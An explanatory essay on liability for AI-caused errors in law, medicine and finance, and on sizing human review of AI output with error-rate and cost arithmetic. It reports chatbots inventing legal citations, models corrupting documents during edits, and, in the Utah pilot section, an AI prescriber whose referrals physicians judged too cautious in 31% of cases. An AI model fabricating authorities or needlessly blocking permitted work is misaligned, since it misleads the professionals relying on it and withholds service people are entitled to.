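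In professional work, someone is usually responsible for a harmful output because they signed off on it. Legislators have started to address gaps in responsibility elsewhere too. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

The more likely problem is that the wrong person answers for the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. This is unfair to her, and it also leaves the cause in place, because a firm that can blame a reviewer for missing an error has less reason to ask why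 she had so little time.

A signer can lack the knowledge she needs even when everyone before her did competent work. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes an analysis that finds, with moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and one supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, this becomes "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Hill calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". It produces a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds needed to justify a decision and the grounds that the person authorising it can see, understand and challenge.

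Something similar happened in *Cork v Smith*, where the associate passed on the invented rule without the program's warning. Hill's theory is untested, and he acknowledges that organisations lost caveats like this long before AI. But it explains why a conscientious signer may not know what she is signing. He proposes holding people responsible in proportion to their influence and control. If the person authorising a decision can't get an adequate account of its grounds, he thinks a smaller or more reversible commitment may be better than more documents.

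### The signer answers in full

Professional bodies such as the SRA usually start from the opposite principle, that the signer answers for everything. This has practical advantages. The client knows whom to hold responsible, nobody has to reconstruct who did what, and the signer can always refuse to sign.

In *SRA v Kumar*, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) applied this principle in its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Abhishek Kumar was a registered foreign lawyer, so the SRA regulated him although he wasn't an English solicitor. In January 2026 the SRA brought proceedings over his conviction for employing a man with no right to work in the UK. Kumar represented himself, and his written defence of 12 March cited four cases.

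All four cases existed, but two had wrong citations, one of them the citation for an unrelated intellectual property case. Kumar relied on the other two for propositions they didn't support. On 8 April the SRA told him about the errors and referred him to *Ayinde*. He replied the next day, admitting that he had used AI and offering corrections, but he had used AI to write that reply as well. It contained another wrong citation and a quotation that the SRA couldn't find in the judgment. On 13 April he admitted this too, and said he didn't have the expertise to verify the AI's output.

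Kumar called his conduct "technological negligence". He blamed exhaustion and ill health, denied intending to mislead, and said he had mistakenly believed that AI was a "lawful drafting aid". He had not known about recent warnings to the profession. He also thought that *Ayinde* didn't apply to him because he was neither a solicitor nor in practice at the time.

The plea failed for several reasons. The SRA had never alleged dishonesty, so his good intentions didn't answer the charge. As a regulated lawyer, he had to meet his profession's standards even while out of practice. His medical evidence didn't show that he was too ill to comply with his duties. The tribunal also took his insistence that the mistake was innocent as a sign that he still didn't understand what he had done wrong. He had started using AI without properly considering the consequences, and he hadn't ensured that his work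 was accurate or satisfied himself that the tools were reliable. "A lawyer is always responsible for the accuracy of his or her output," the tribunal wrote. It added that the same problem could arise with a search engine, or with another person's work for which a solicitor was responsible.

The tribunal accepted that not every mistake is misconduct, and it didn't treat typographical errors in the citations as serious enough to qualify. But it gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that Kumar had repeated his errors after the SRA had explained them. He had acted only for himself, which reduced the harm, but the tribunal refused to count this in his favour because he stood to benefit from the false material. It struck him off. A commentary on Mondaq questions whether he would have received the same sanction without the criminal conviction, but the tribunal said in its judgment that it would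 have struck him off for either matter alone.

It was easy to hold Kumar fully responsible. He used the AI, adopted its output and sent the documents himself, and no employer had chosen the tool or limited his time. By 9 April he also knew that the AI had misled him. If he couldn't verify a case, he could have left it out. A person's first error may come from not knowing how a tool fails, but after a clear warning they can't use that excuse for a second. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Withers* was in the same position when he filed more invented cases two months after apologising. *Kumar* is a much weaker guide to the responsibility of a signer whose employer chose the tool and set a short deadline.

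The signer has more protection when a client sues for compensation. Under the *Bolam* test, an English professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of her profession would have acted as she did, provided their view is logically defensible. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects this test to apply to clinicians who use AI. A doctor who checked an output as responsible colleagues would have done might therefore owe no compensation, even if the output was wrong and injured a patient.

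The standard can also change as tools improve. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* suggests that professionals may find it harder to defend a blanket refusal to use a tool that is reliable and clearly better than manual work. It also says that complying with professional guidance won't automatically defeat a claim, and predicts that disputes will depend on records of why a firm chose a tool and how people checked its output. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that whether clinicians may, must or must not rely on a system depends on its transparency before deployment and on how well people can interpret it afterwards. The signer's duty would then depend partly on what the maker disclosed.

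Some doctors already act as if they carry all the risk. In the interview study *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians wanted an AI drug recommendation tool to give them contact details for people who could independently validate its outputs. They also wanted to keep consulting colleagues and recording the advice in their notes, because they worried about how a malpractice case would treat the AI's recommendation. Such a note may help the doctor's defence, but the consultation protects the patient only if the colleague examines the case. A colleague who just reads the AI's answer adds little evidence that it is right.

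A model has no licence to lose, so discipline has to fall on people, but not necessarily on those who signed the work. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, mentions programmers as a possibility. The manager who decided how the tool would be used is another.

### The firm and the supervisor

English law already makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing private law applies to harm caused by AI. The statement isn't law, but judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

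CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that an employer may be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of AI. Vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong without being at fault oneself. Stevens & Bolton point out that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it isn't a legal person.

This leaves a small version of Matthias's gap. If an associate carelessly overlooks a deadline in a contract, her firm must compensate the client even when her supervisors did nothing wrong. But if an AI system misses the same deadline and everyone who used it took reasonable care, no employee was negligent, so the firm is not vicariously liable. The client may still have a claim if the firm promised a particular result in its contract with the client or was careless in choosing the tool.

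Some organisations also have non-delegable duties, which they can't discharge by handing the work to someone else. The taskforce added a discussion of them to its final statement. Clyde & Co expects these duties to apply to NHS trusts that use AI, and Mills & Reeve reads the statement to mean that organisations in sectors such as healthcare may remain liable for AI-related harm.

Some decisions about fake citations have reached beyond the individual who used the AI, as Mullen's did in *Cork v Smith*. Solicitor News reports another case, in which Judge Grimshaw declined to start contempt proceedings because there was too little evidence that the solicitors had put false material before the court knowingly, rather than negligently or recklessly. But he sent the judgment to the SRA so that it could consider disciplinary action against both solicitors and their firm, AML Legal. The referral put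 the firm's own conduct in question, though it was not a finding of misconduct.

Supervisors often say they didn't know anyone had used AI, but that didn't spare the two supervisors in *Cork v Smith* or the two local lawyers in *Withers*. That seems right for citations, which somebody should check no matter who or what produced them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that supervisors risk breaching their own duties if they let subordinates use AI without making sure those subordinates understand the danger of fabrication and verify the output. It cites a Massachusetts case in which a senior lawyer tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations.

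A firm can also cause errors by leaving too little time for review, but neither Mullen nor Aycock based a ruling on that. The supervisors in *Cork v Smith* needed only a few minutes to look up one rule. Courts have less often had to consider a reviewer who needed two hours and got 20 minutes.

### The vendor and the duty to cross-examine

Yao compares a professional who relies on AI to one who relies on a specialist consultant, such as a physician who follows a radiologist's reading. The physician has what Yao calls a duty to cross-examine the advice. She must use her own judgement, notice obviously wrong recommendations, and ask questions when the advice is ambiguous or outside the consultant's competence. But she can't do this well if the consultant hides how uncertain the advice is or where it came from. Yao therefore proposes a matching duty on AI developers to show users the system's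 sources and uncertainty, and to flag unusual cases for which the system had little training data.

Yao applies this to *Mata*, the case about the ChatGPT brief. If the interface presented invented cases as retrieved authorities, with no warning or sources, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant would have to show that the developer, in the course of business, carelessly supplied false information for someone's guidance, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. If the interface instead labelled the cases as unverified and included an instruction to check a legal database, the lawyers would be mainly at fault. On this test, the vendor in *Cork v Smith* has a good defence because its program repeatedly showed the associate instructions to check the source.

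The duty to cross-examine, as Yao defines it, does little about errors of omission. Vendors might also meet their obligations by putting the same warning on every output, which users would soon ignore.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set a higher standard that addresses the second weakness. They think generic disclaimers are not enough, and that a system should tell the user what to do about a particular limitation and keep doing so if she questions the answer or asks for confirmation. She should also be able to see whether a source supports the specific claim, find out why the system selected it, and challenge the result.

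Yao's list of what developers should supply includes confidence scores, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues that a model's own confidence doesn't count as calibrated until someone has tested it on separate reference cases. It favors a panel that lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and conditions that would change the recommendation. An untested score of 95% could do more harm than no score, because it gives the signer a false reason to stop checking.

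Some vendors' terms instead leave the checking to the user. Avant's *But AI told me so* describes a hypothetical doctor who asks a clinical AI tool about a dose. The answer sounds confident and includes references, but the dose is suitable only for intensive care, and her patient is on an ordinary ward without monitoring. Under the vendor's terms, she should, in effect, have checked the original sources. Avant objects that the product's whole appeal is that she doesn't need to. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that vendors' official documentation for AI legal research tools didn't make clear where lawyers should be cautious.

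In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The journalist also hadn't believed it. The disclaimers might have helped OpenAI less if the journalist had been a paying professional using a tool sold as reliable.

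A similar argument failed in a Canadian case against Air Canada, cited in New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments in 2024 and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. However, Air Canada wasn't the software's vendor, and neither case involved a professional suing a vendor over work she had signed.

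Under English statute, a business generally can't use a disclaimer to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for negligent financial loss only if the term is reasonable. A clause telling doctors to check everything might still help a vendor show that the doctor was mostly at fault. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A company that sells a research tool specifically to lawyers would find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee their reliance on it.

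### Sharing liability by who could have checked

Hill's principle that people should answer in proportion to their control suggests dividing liability among everyone who could have caught or prevented the error. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* holds researchers responsible for the work they outsource, and adds that the people who designed, marketed and sold the technology may sometimes share that responsibility.

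One objection is that the victim shouldn't have to wait while three parties argue about percentages. English law already allows a victim to claim the full amount from any one of several parties liable for the same damage, and that party can then seek contributions from the rest. A fair division also requires good records. Yao proposes that courts reconstruct events from a log of prompts, outputs and approvals, and hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging.

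An invented case shows how the four positions differ. A surveying firm uses an AI tool to draft valuation reports for lenders and allows 20 minutes to review each one. A junior valuer receives a report on a warehouse with a 90-page lease that would take two hours to read. The tool failed to process the last 40 pages, which include a clause allowing the tenant to leave after three years, so the report lists the tenant as committed for ten years. The valuer checks the rent and floor area against the lease, signs the report and files it. The tenant leaves, and the lender loses £400,000 because it relied on the report.

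If the junior who signed is liable for the whole loss, she owes £400,000 that she almost certainly doesn't have. She bears some blame, because she knew she hadn't read the lease and could have refused to sign or disclosed in the report that she hadn't read it. No responsible body of valuers would vouch for lease terms they hadn't read. But making her pay would leave the lender out of pocket, and the next junior would still have the same 20-minute slot.

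If the firm answers for the harm, the lender is much more likely to get its money, and the cost falls on the people who knew how long leases are and can change the slot. This is a better result, though it may let the vendor off too lightly.

The vendor's position depends on what the tool displayed. If it displayed "lease analysed", it hid a failure that the vendor could have disclosed to every customer with very little effort. If it displayed that 40 pages were unread, the vendor has done what Yao asks, and the lender must seek redress from the firm.

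The table adds a shared outcome, using rough percentages that a court might or might not accept.

| Position | Tool said "lease analysed" | Tool warned that 40 pages were unread |
|---|---|---|
| Signer answers in full | Junior: £400,000 | Junior: £400,000 |
| Firm answers | Firm: £400,000 | Firm: £400,000 |
| Vendor answers for concealed uncertainty | Vendor: £400,000 | Vendor: nothing |
| Shared by who could have checked | Firm: £200,000; vendor: £160,000; junior: £40,000 | Firm: £320,000; junior: £80,000 |

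The junior's share is larger in the last column because she ignored a specific warning, though her employer would normally pay the lender for her negligence as well as its own. The shared position is the only one that gives both the firm and the vendor a reason to change when the tool doesn't show that it has failed. It works best if the firm compensates the lender first and then pursues the vendor, so the lender doesn't have to investigate software it has never seen.

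Discipline should be divided differently. The junior deserves some sanction for signing for something she hadn't read, but the manager who set the review time made the same failure likely in every report with a long lease. A rule could require that manager to sign for the review time and the choice of tool. Sharma, writing in the Washington University Law Review, proposes a more ambitious version for engineers, who would need a licence to build commercial AI products and could lose it for malpractice. This would make a professional answerable for the design as well as the output, although a single engineer may control little of a large system and has no say in how long a customer spends on review.

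### What insurers exclude and require

Whether the lender gets its £400,000 may depend on the firm's professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over negligent work. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* warns that policies may exclude unsupervised or unmanaged use of AI. If AI replaces too much human analysis, an insurer may also question whether the firm was providing professional services. Underwriters increasingly look at a firm's AI governance, controls and training when they assess its risk.

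Exclusions can be much broader than that. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability, that excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. English solicitors have more protection because the SRA sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and limits what insurers may exclude. Other professions may not have this protection, nor may any extra cover that a law firm buys above the minimum. Clyde & Co advises clinical negligence insurers to consider how their policies expressly deal with AI, so the wording may well change at the next renewal.

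An exclusion for "unsupervised" AI use would be hard to apply to the surveying firm, because a qualified person reviewed the report but had only a sixth of the time she needed to read the lease. If the insurer refused to pay, the lender would lose its money in the cases where review was weakest. The threat of refusal might persuade the firm to allow more time, but only if managers know about the exclusion before a claim arrives. A firm that relies on short reviews should ask its insurer now whether they count as supervision, and get the answer in writing.

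## Deciding which outputs need a human check, and how thorough

A firm that gives every AI output the same review will spend too long on some and not long enough on others. The surveying firm's 20 minutes might have been enough for a two-page tenancy agreement but was far too short for a 90-page lease. To match the check to the work, a firm can split the task into parts, list the errors each part might contain, and estimate how frequent, severe and detectable those errors are before choosing a check.

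### From the task to the check

"Review the report" is a poor instruction because one report can contain several kinds of work. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to draft reports on how likely each customer is to launder money. The tool copies identity details from a passport, summarises a year of payments and searches the news for criminal allegations. Copying the identity details is clerical work, but the tool could also recommend closing the account, which is the judgement that the compliance officer signs for.

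For each part, the bank should list what could be wrong and what could be missing. Omissions are easy to forget because nearly all the publicised cases involve invented facts.

Then the bank estimates the frequency, severity and detectability of each error. Williams thinks a lawyer must know these three things about a tool. Even rough numbers are better than a label such as "high risk", because a firm can compare an error rate and a sum of money with the cost of a check. The table shows how the bank might do this.

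| Part of the report | Possible error | Share of reports | Severity | Can a reader spot it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | Clumsy sentence | 1 in 5 | Trivial | Yes | No check |
| Identity details | Wrong digit | 1 in 500 | Minor, because another system rejects mismatches | Yes, against the passport | Spot check |
| Payment summary | Payment described wrongly | 1 in 30 | Serious | Yes, against the statement | Full check |
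| News search | Fraud conviction missing | 1 in 70 | Severe | No | Re-performance |
| Advice to close the account | Weak grounds that sound strong | Unknown | Severe for the customer | Not reliably | Don't use the tool |

In a spot check, the reviewer examines a random sample of outputs and lets the rest through. In a full check, she compares every output with its sources. In re-performance, someone redoes the news search from scratch.

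According to Williams, the New York court system's interim policy for judges and staff deems general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may invent citations and analysis, but it treats translation and transcription as less sensitive. He also points out that approval by the courts' technology division means a tool is safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A compliance officer could easily assume that a product on her employer's approved list is suitable for her task.

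Splitting a task creates a risk that every part will be right but the conclusion wrong. A payment to a customer's cousin and a news story about the cousin's company may each look harmless alone. Someone still has to read the whole report and consider what the parts mean together.

### Why reading rarely exposes an omission

A reviewer can look up an invented allegation in the AI tool's news summary, but nothing in the summary points to a fraud conviction that the tool left out. Even if the summary says "no adverse press found", she can test that only by searching the press herself.

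Omissions also take more work to find than errors in what the output says. A reviewer might check what an AI summary of 10,000 documents includes by looking up 30 statements, but to find what it leaves out, she has to know what is in the documents. This difference is largest when the source material is much longer than the output, which is mostly when people use AI.

A reviewer can spot an omission by reading the output if they know from another source what it should contain. A checklist would show that a lease summary has no entry for break clauses. A page count would have revealed the 40 unread pages at the surveying firm. An accountant can check whether the opening balance plus the listed payments equals the closing balance. These methods find gaps in things that people can list or count, but they won't find a legal argument that nobody thought of.

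Otherwise someone has to redo the work, though not always all of it. The bank could repeat only the news search, or redo a random sample of reports to learn how often the tool misses something. Whoever redoes the work shouldn't see the AI's version first, because breast-screening readers with AI prompts found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed.

Comparing the two lists can also help estimate how many relevant articles both searches missed. Suppose the tool finds 40 relevant articles, a person finds 45, and 36 appear on both lists. The person found 36 of the tool's 40, or 90%. If she also found 90% of all relevant articles, there are about 50 in total (45 ÷ 0.9). The two lists contain 49 different articles, so about one is still missing. This estimate will be too low if the person and the tool tend to miss the same obscure articles, which is likely.

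### Error rates measured in 2026

Published error rates can provide a first estimate, but only if they come from recent software doing the same kind of task. This rules out the older figures for legal AI that Williams cites.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often chatbots invent cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as wrong only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference, so a real case that didn't support the argument counted as correct. Early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but the later GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong.

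For someone who signs whole documents, the risk of error is higher than the rate per citation may suggest. If a brief has 20 citations and the errors are independent, a 1.23% error rate means 22% of briefs contain at least one bad citation, and a 6.57% rate means 74% do. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, so the reviewer has more to look up and is less likely to recognise the cases.

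These results seem to conflict with Charlotin's view that the number of court cases is falling because models have improved. But the experiment tested only ChatGPT's free default models, and GPT-5.1 is no longer new. The results and Charlotin's view could both be right if lawyers have moved to research tools that retrieve real cases.

Editing an existing document carries different risks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 professional domains from accounting to music notation. The researchers gave 19 models real documents and paired each editing task with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could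 measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task. They scored content rather than wording, so reordering the ingredients in a recipe carried no penalty, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 carried a large one.

After 20 interactions, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 98%, the researchers' standard for readiness, in only 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss. Four models did slightly worse with tools to edit files and run code, though the researchers used a basic setup and a better one might help.

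Laban and colleagues warn readers to interpret their scores in light of the setup, in which each model also received irrelevant documents. The 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of AI-edited documents contain an error, or that a single edit ruins a quarter of a page. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after two interactions and 80.9% after 20, an average loss of about 1% per interaction. A reviewer who compares each draft with the previous one may therefore see little wrong each time while the damage accumulates, so she should compare the final version with the original. That also exposes deletions, because here she has the complete original text.

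AI can also do part of the checking, but the share of errors it catches depends on the type of error. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal excerpts and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Williams cites this benchmark for its many false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. An ordinary brief has a smaller share of wrong citations, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. All the planted errors were errors of commission, so the test did not measure whether models catch omissions.

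Some outputs, such as advice to choose one of two suppliers, may have no correct answer to check against. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how stable such a recommendation is. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, reorder or reword the options, add plausible details, and then move to related situations. If the recommendation changes under repetition or rewording, they treat it as unsupported. If it changes only when they add details, they treat it as conditionally supported. In their tests, people who judged the questions independently tended to agree more with recommendations that stayed the same through more of these changes.

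This test is better at exposing bad advice than at confirming good advice. If a recommendation changes because someone listed the suppliers in a different order, the reviewer can discard it without reading the argument. A recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### What a check is worth

With these estimates, a firm can work out how much a check is worth. The number of wrong outputs that get through is:

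**Escaped errors = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

A check pays for itself when:

**Error rate × catch rate × loss per escaped error > cost of the check**

The catch rate appears in the second formula because a check prevents losses only from errors that the reviewer finds.

Suppose the invented bank produces 1,000 AI-drafted customer-risk reports a month, and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. Each check costs £200, and each error they miss costs £20,000. The bank then switches to a tool with a 1% error rate. Because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, their catch rate falls to 30%.

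| | Original tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 30 | 3 |
| Escaped | 20 | 7 |
| Value of one check | £600 | £60 |
| Cost of one check | £200 | £200 |
| Monthly result of checking | £400,000 gain | £140,000 loss |

With the original tool, the bank should check every report. With the better tool, checking every report would cost £200,000 a month and prevent £60,000 of losses. Without checks, ten errors would escape, half as many as when the bank checked every report from the original tool. At a 30% catch rate, checking would save money only if the error rate exceeded 3.3% or an escaped error cost more than about £67,000.

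Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but a range is often enough. If the bank thinks that 3% to 8% of reports are wrong and that reviewers catch 40% to 60% of those, a check is worth at least £240. That is more than the check costs, so the bank doesn't need a more precise estimate.

A firm can use the same method to decide how thorough a check should be, provided it compares what each extra step adds. Suppose a quick read costs £50 and catches 40% of errors, a full check costs £200 and catches 60%, and re-performance costs £900 and catches 90%. If 5% of reports contain an error and each missed error costs £20,000, the net gains per report are £350, £400 and £0, so the full check is best. Re-performance would cost £700 more than the full check but prevent only £300 more in losses. If each missed error cost £100,000 instead, the net gains would be £1,950, £2,800 and £3,600, and re-performance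 would be best.

The reason for a spot check is to learn whether the error rate has changed. On this arithmetic, the errors it catches don't justify it. If checking a report is worth more than it costs, the bank should check them all, and if it isn't, the bank loses money on each report it checks. But suppose the better tool deteriorates after an update and 5% of its reports are wrong again. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 reports. The bank can use the results to decide when to resume full checks, even though the spot check itself stops few errors.

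The formula also leaves out correct reports that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If she rejects 2% of them, she will turn down about 20 correct reports a month from the better tool while catching three wrong ones. Suppose each mistaken rejection costs £5,000, perhaps because the bank loses a good customer. The bank would then lose money on the check even if the check itself were free, because her mistakes would cost about £99,000 a month and catching the wrong reports would save £60,000.

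### When checking takes the time that the tool saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers will often gain almost nothing from generative AI because the more efficient it makes them, the more output they have to verify by hand. He says they have to verify it because the tools are opaque and disconnected from reality, and because lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to clients and courts.

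The time saved is the hours the work would take unaided, minus the hours spent using the tool and checking its output. Suppose a legal memo takes five hours to write without AI and half an hour with it. If checking takes one hour, the lawyer saves three and a half hours. If checking takes four and a half hours, she saves nothing, and if she has to redo the research and analysis to look for omissions, she may lose time.

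The contested claim is that checking grows in line with the time saved. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence. Yuvaraj himself calls the claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). It is nearly true by definition for work that must be fully redone to be checked, but many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, a surgeon describes an AI tool that searched a young patient's extensive record and found that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. The surgeon confirmed this by talking to the patient.

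Law Journal Newsletters (2026) suggests that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. High stakes make checking more important, but they don't always make it slow. For example, a quotation in a supreme court brief matters a great deal, but comparing it with the judgment takes a minute. An AI tool saves the most time when an answer is slow to find but quick to confirm.

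AI can have benefits other than saving time. In the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors were more likely to list the right diagnosis with the AI assistant, although consultations took 10.7% longer. That result might satisfy a clinic that wanted fewer missed diagnoses, but it would disappoint one that bought the assistant to shorten appointments.

The paradox is most dangerous when a firm has already relied on the expected saving, for example by cutting its fees or shortening its deadlines. Checking the output properly then makes the work unprofitable or late. Liu and colleagues cite several American cases in which lawyers blamed lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations.

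### Losses that fall on other people

A firm that follows the formula will count only its own losses. The bank's £20,000 might cover fines and the cost of an investigation, but a money launderer it misses also harms the people he defrauded. Suppose those people lose another £60,000 for each error the bank misses. With the better tool, a check is then worth £60 to the bank but £240 to everyone together. The check costs £200, so it is worth doing overall, but the bank has no financial reason to do it.

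This is the best economic argument for a mandate. The mandate works only if skipping a check costs the bank more than doing it. The bank gains £140 each time it skips, so if inspectors would discover one skipped check in 50, the penalty has to exceed £7,000. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-drafted briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation make failing to check more expensive than checking. This is plausible, but the thousands of cases in Charlotin's database show that many people either don't make this calculation or don't expect to get caught.

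In litigation, when a filer doesn't check citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it instead, as Liu and colleagues point out. Together they may spend far longer than the filer would have, because several people may each have to establish that a case doesn't exist. And as AI makes drafting cheaper, people may file more documents, which would add to the courts' work even if each document contained fewer errors.

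Compensation could in principle replace a mandate, since a bank that had to pay everyone's losses would consider them when deciding how much to check. But victims often can't trace their loss to an unchecked report, and a refund may cover only the fee. Yuvaraj mentions that Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with allegedly AI-generated mistakes, but that refund doesn't compensate anyone else who relied on the report.

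But third-party losses don't justify every mandate. If outsiders lost £20,000 per escaped error instead of £60,000, a check on the better tool's reports would be worth £120 to everyone combined, and requiring it would waste £80 per report. A mandate written for the original tool can become wasteful when the tool improves, so a regulator should set a date for reviewing the mandate.

### The case against a compulsory human check

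Some evidence suggests that human review adds nothing, or even makes results worse. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians who used it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who worked without it. A hospital that let physicians decide every case would apparently have lost most of that advantage.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found across 106 experiments that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses relative to the better of the two came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer does when she accepts or rejects an output.

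In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions with less human review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and that the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and the system then handles that class alone.

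TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the remaining 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. If physicians nearly always agree and the system already errs towards caution, doctors might do more good by spending their time elsewhere.

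A second company, Nolla Health, started using AI to write new prescriptions for acne treatments in October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

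### How far the evidence goes

Goh and colleagues' trial tested how well physicians use a chatbot, not how well they check its answers. The physicians could ask it whatever they liked, and nobody gave them a finished answer to accept or reject. The cases were also written summaries, with the relevant facts already collected. In practice, much of a doctor's contribution is deciding what to ask and noticing what the patient doesn't mention. When the Spanish doctors had to question a simulated patient themselves, the AI assistant did improve their results.

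The meta-analysis gives a rule-maker more reason to worry, because its result covers many tasks. But an average across tasks can't show whether a particular check works. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. This supports requiring a check where the reviewer has information the tool lacks, such as what a client said on the phone, and dropping it where the reviewer has only the same file and less skill than the tool. Most of the pooled experiments predate today's systems, which may now outperform people at some tasks where people used to be better.

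The 91% figure from Utah warrants caution. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new medicine, a careful physician could agree with its recommendation and approve a dangerous combination.

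In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. If no physician had looked, these renewals, about 6.5 of every 100 requests, would have gone to a pharmacy without that information. Many would have been harmless, but some might not have been. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care is a different task, so that figure was not a good estimate for renewals.

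The pilots were also still using human checks when these results came out. Utah's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to be suspended, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended it partly on the grounds that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. These early reviews are a way to estimate the error rate before deciding whether to continue them.

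How much these checks can establish about the error rate depends on the number of cases reviewed. If a physician finds no errors in 100 acne prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 250 renewals without an error, it could still be as high as 1.2%. These are 95% upper limits, and they assume the physician would notice every error. An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but even 1.2% could be far too high for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

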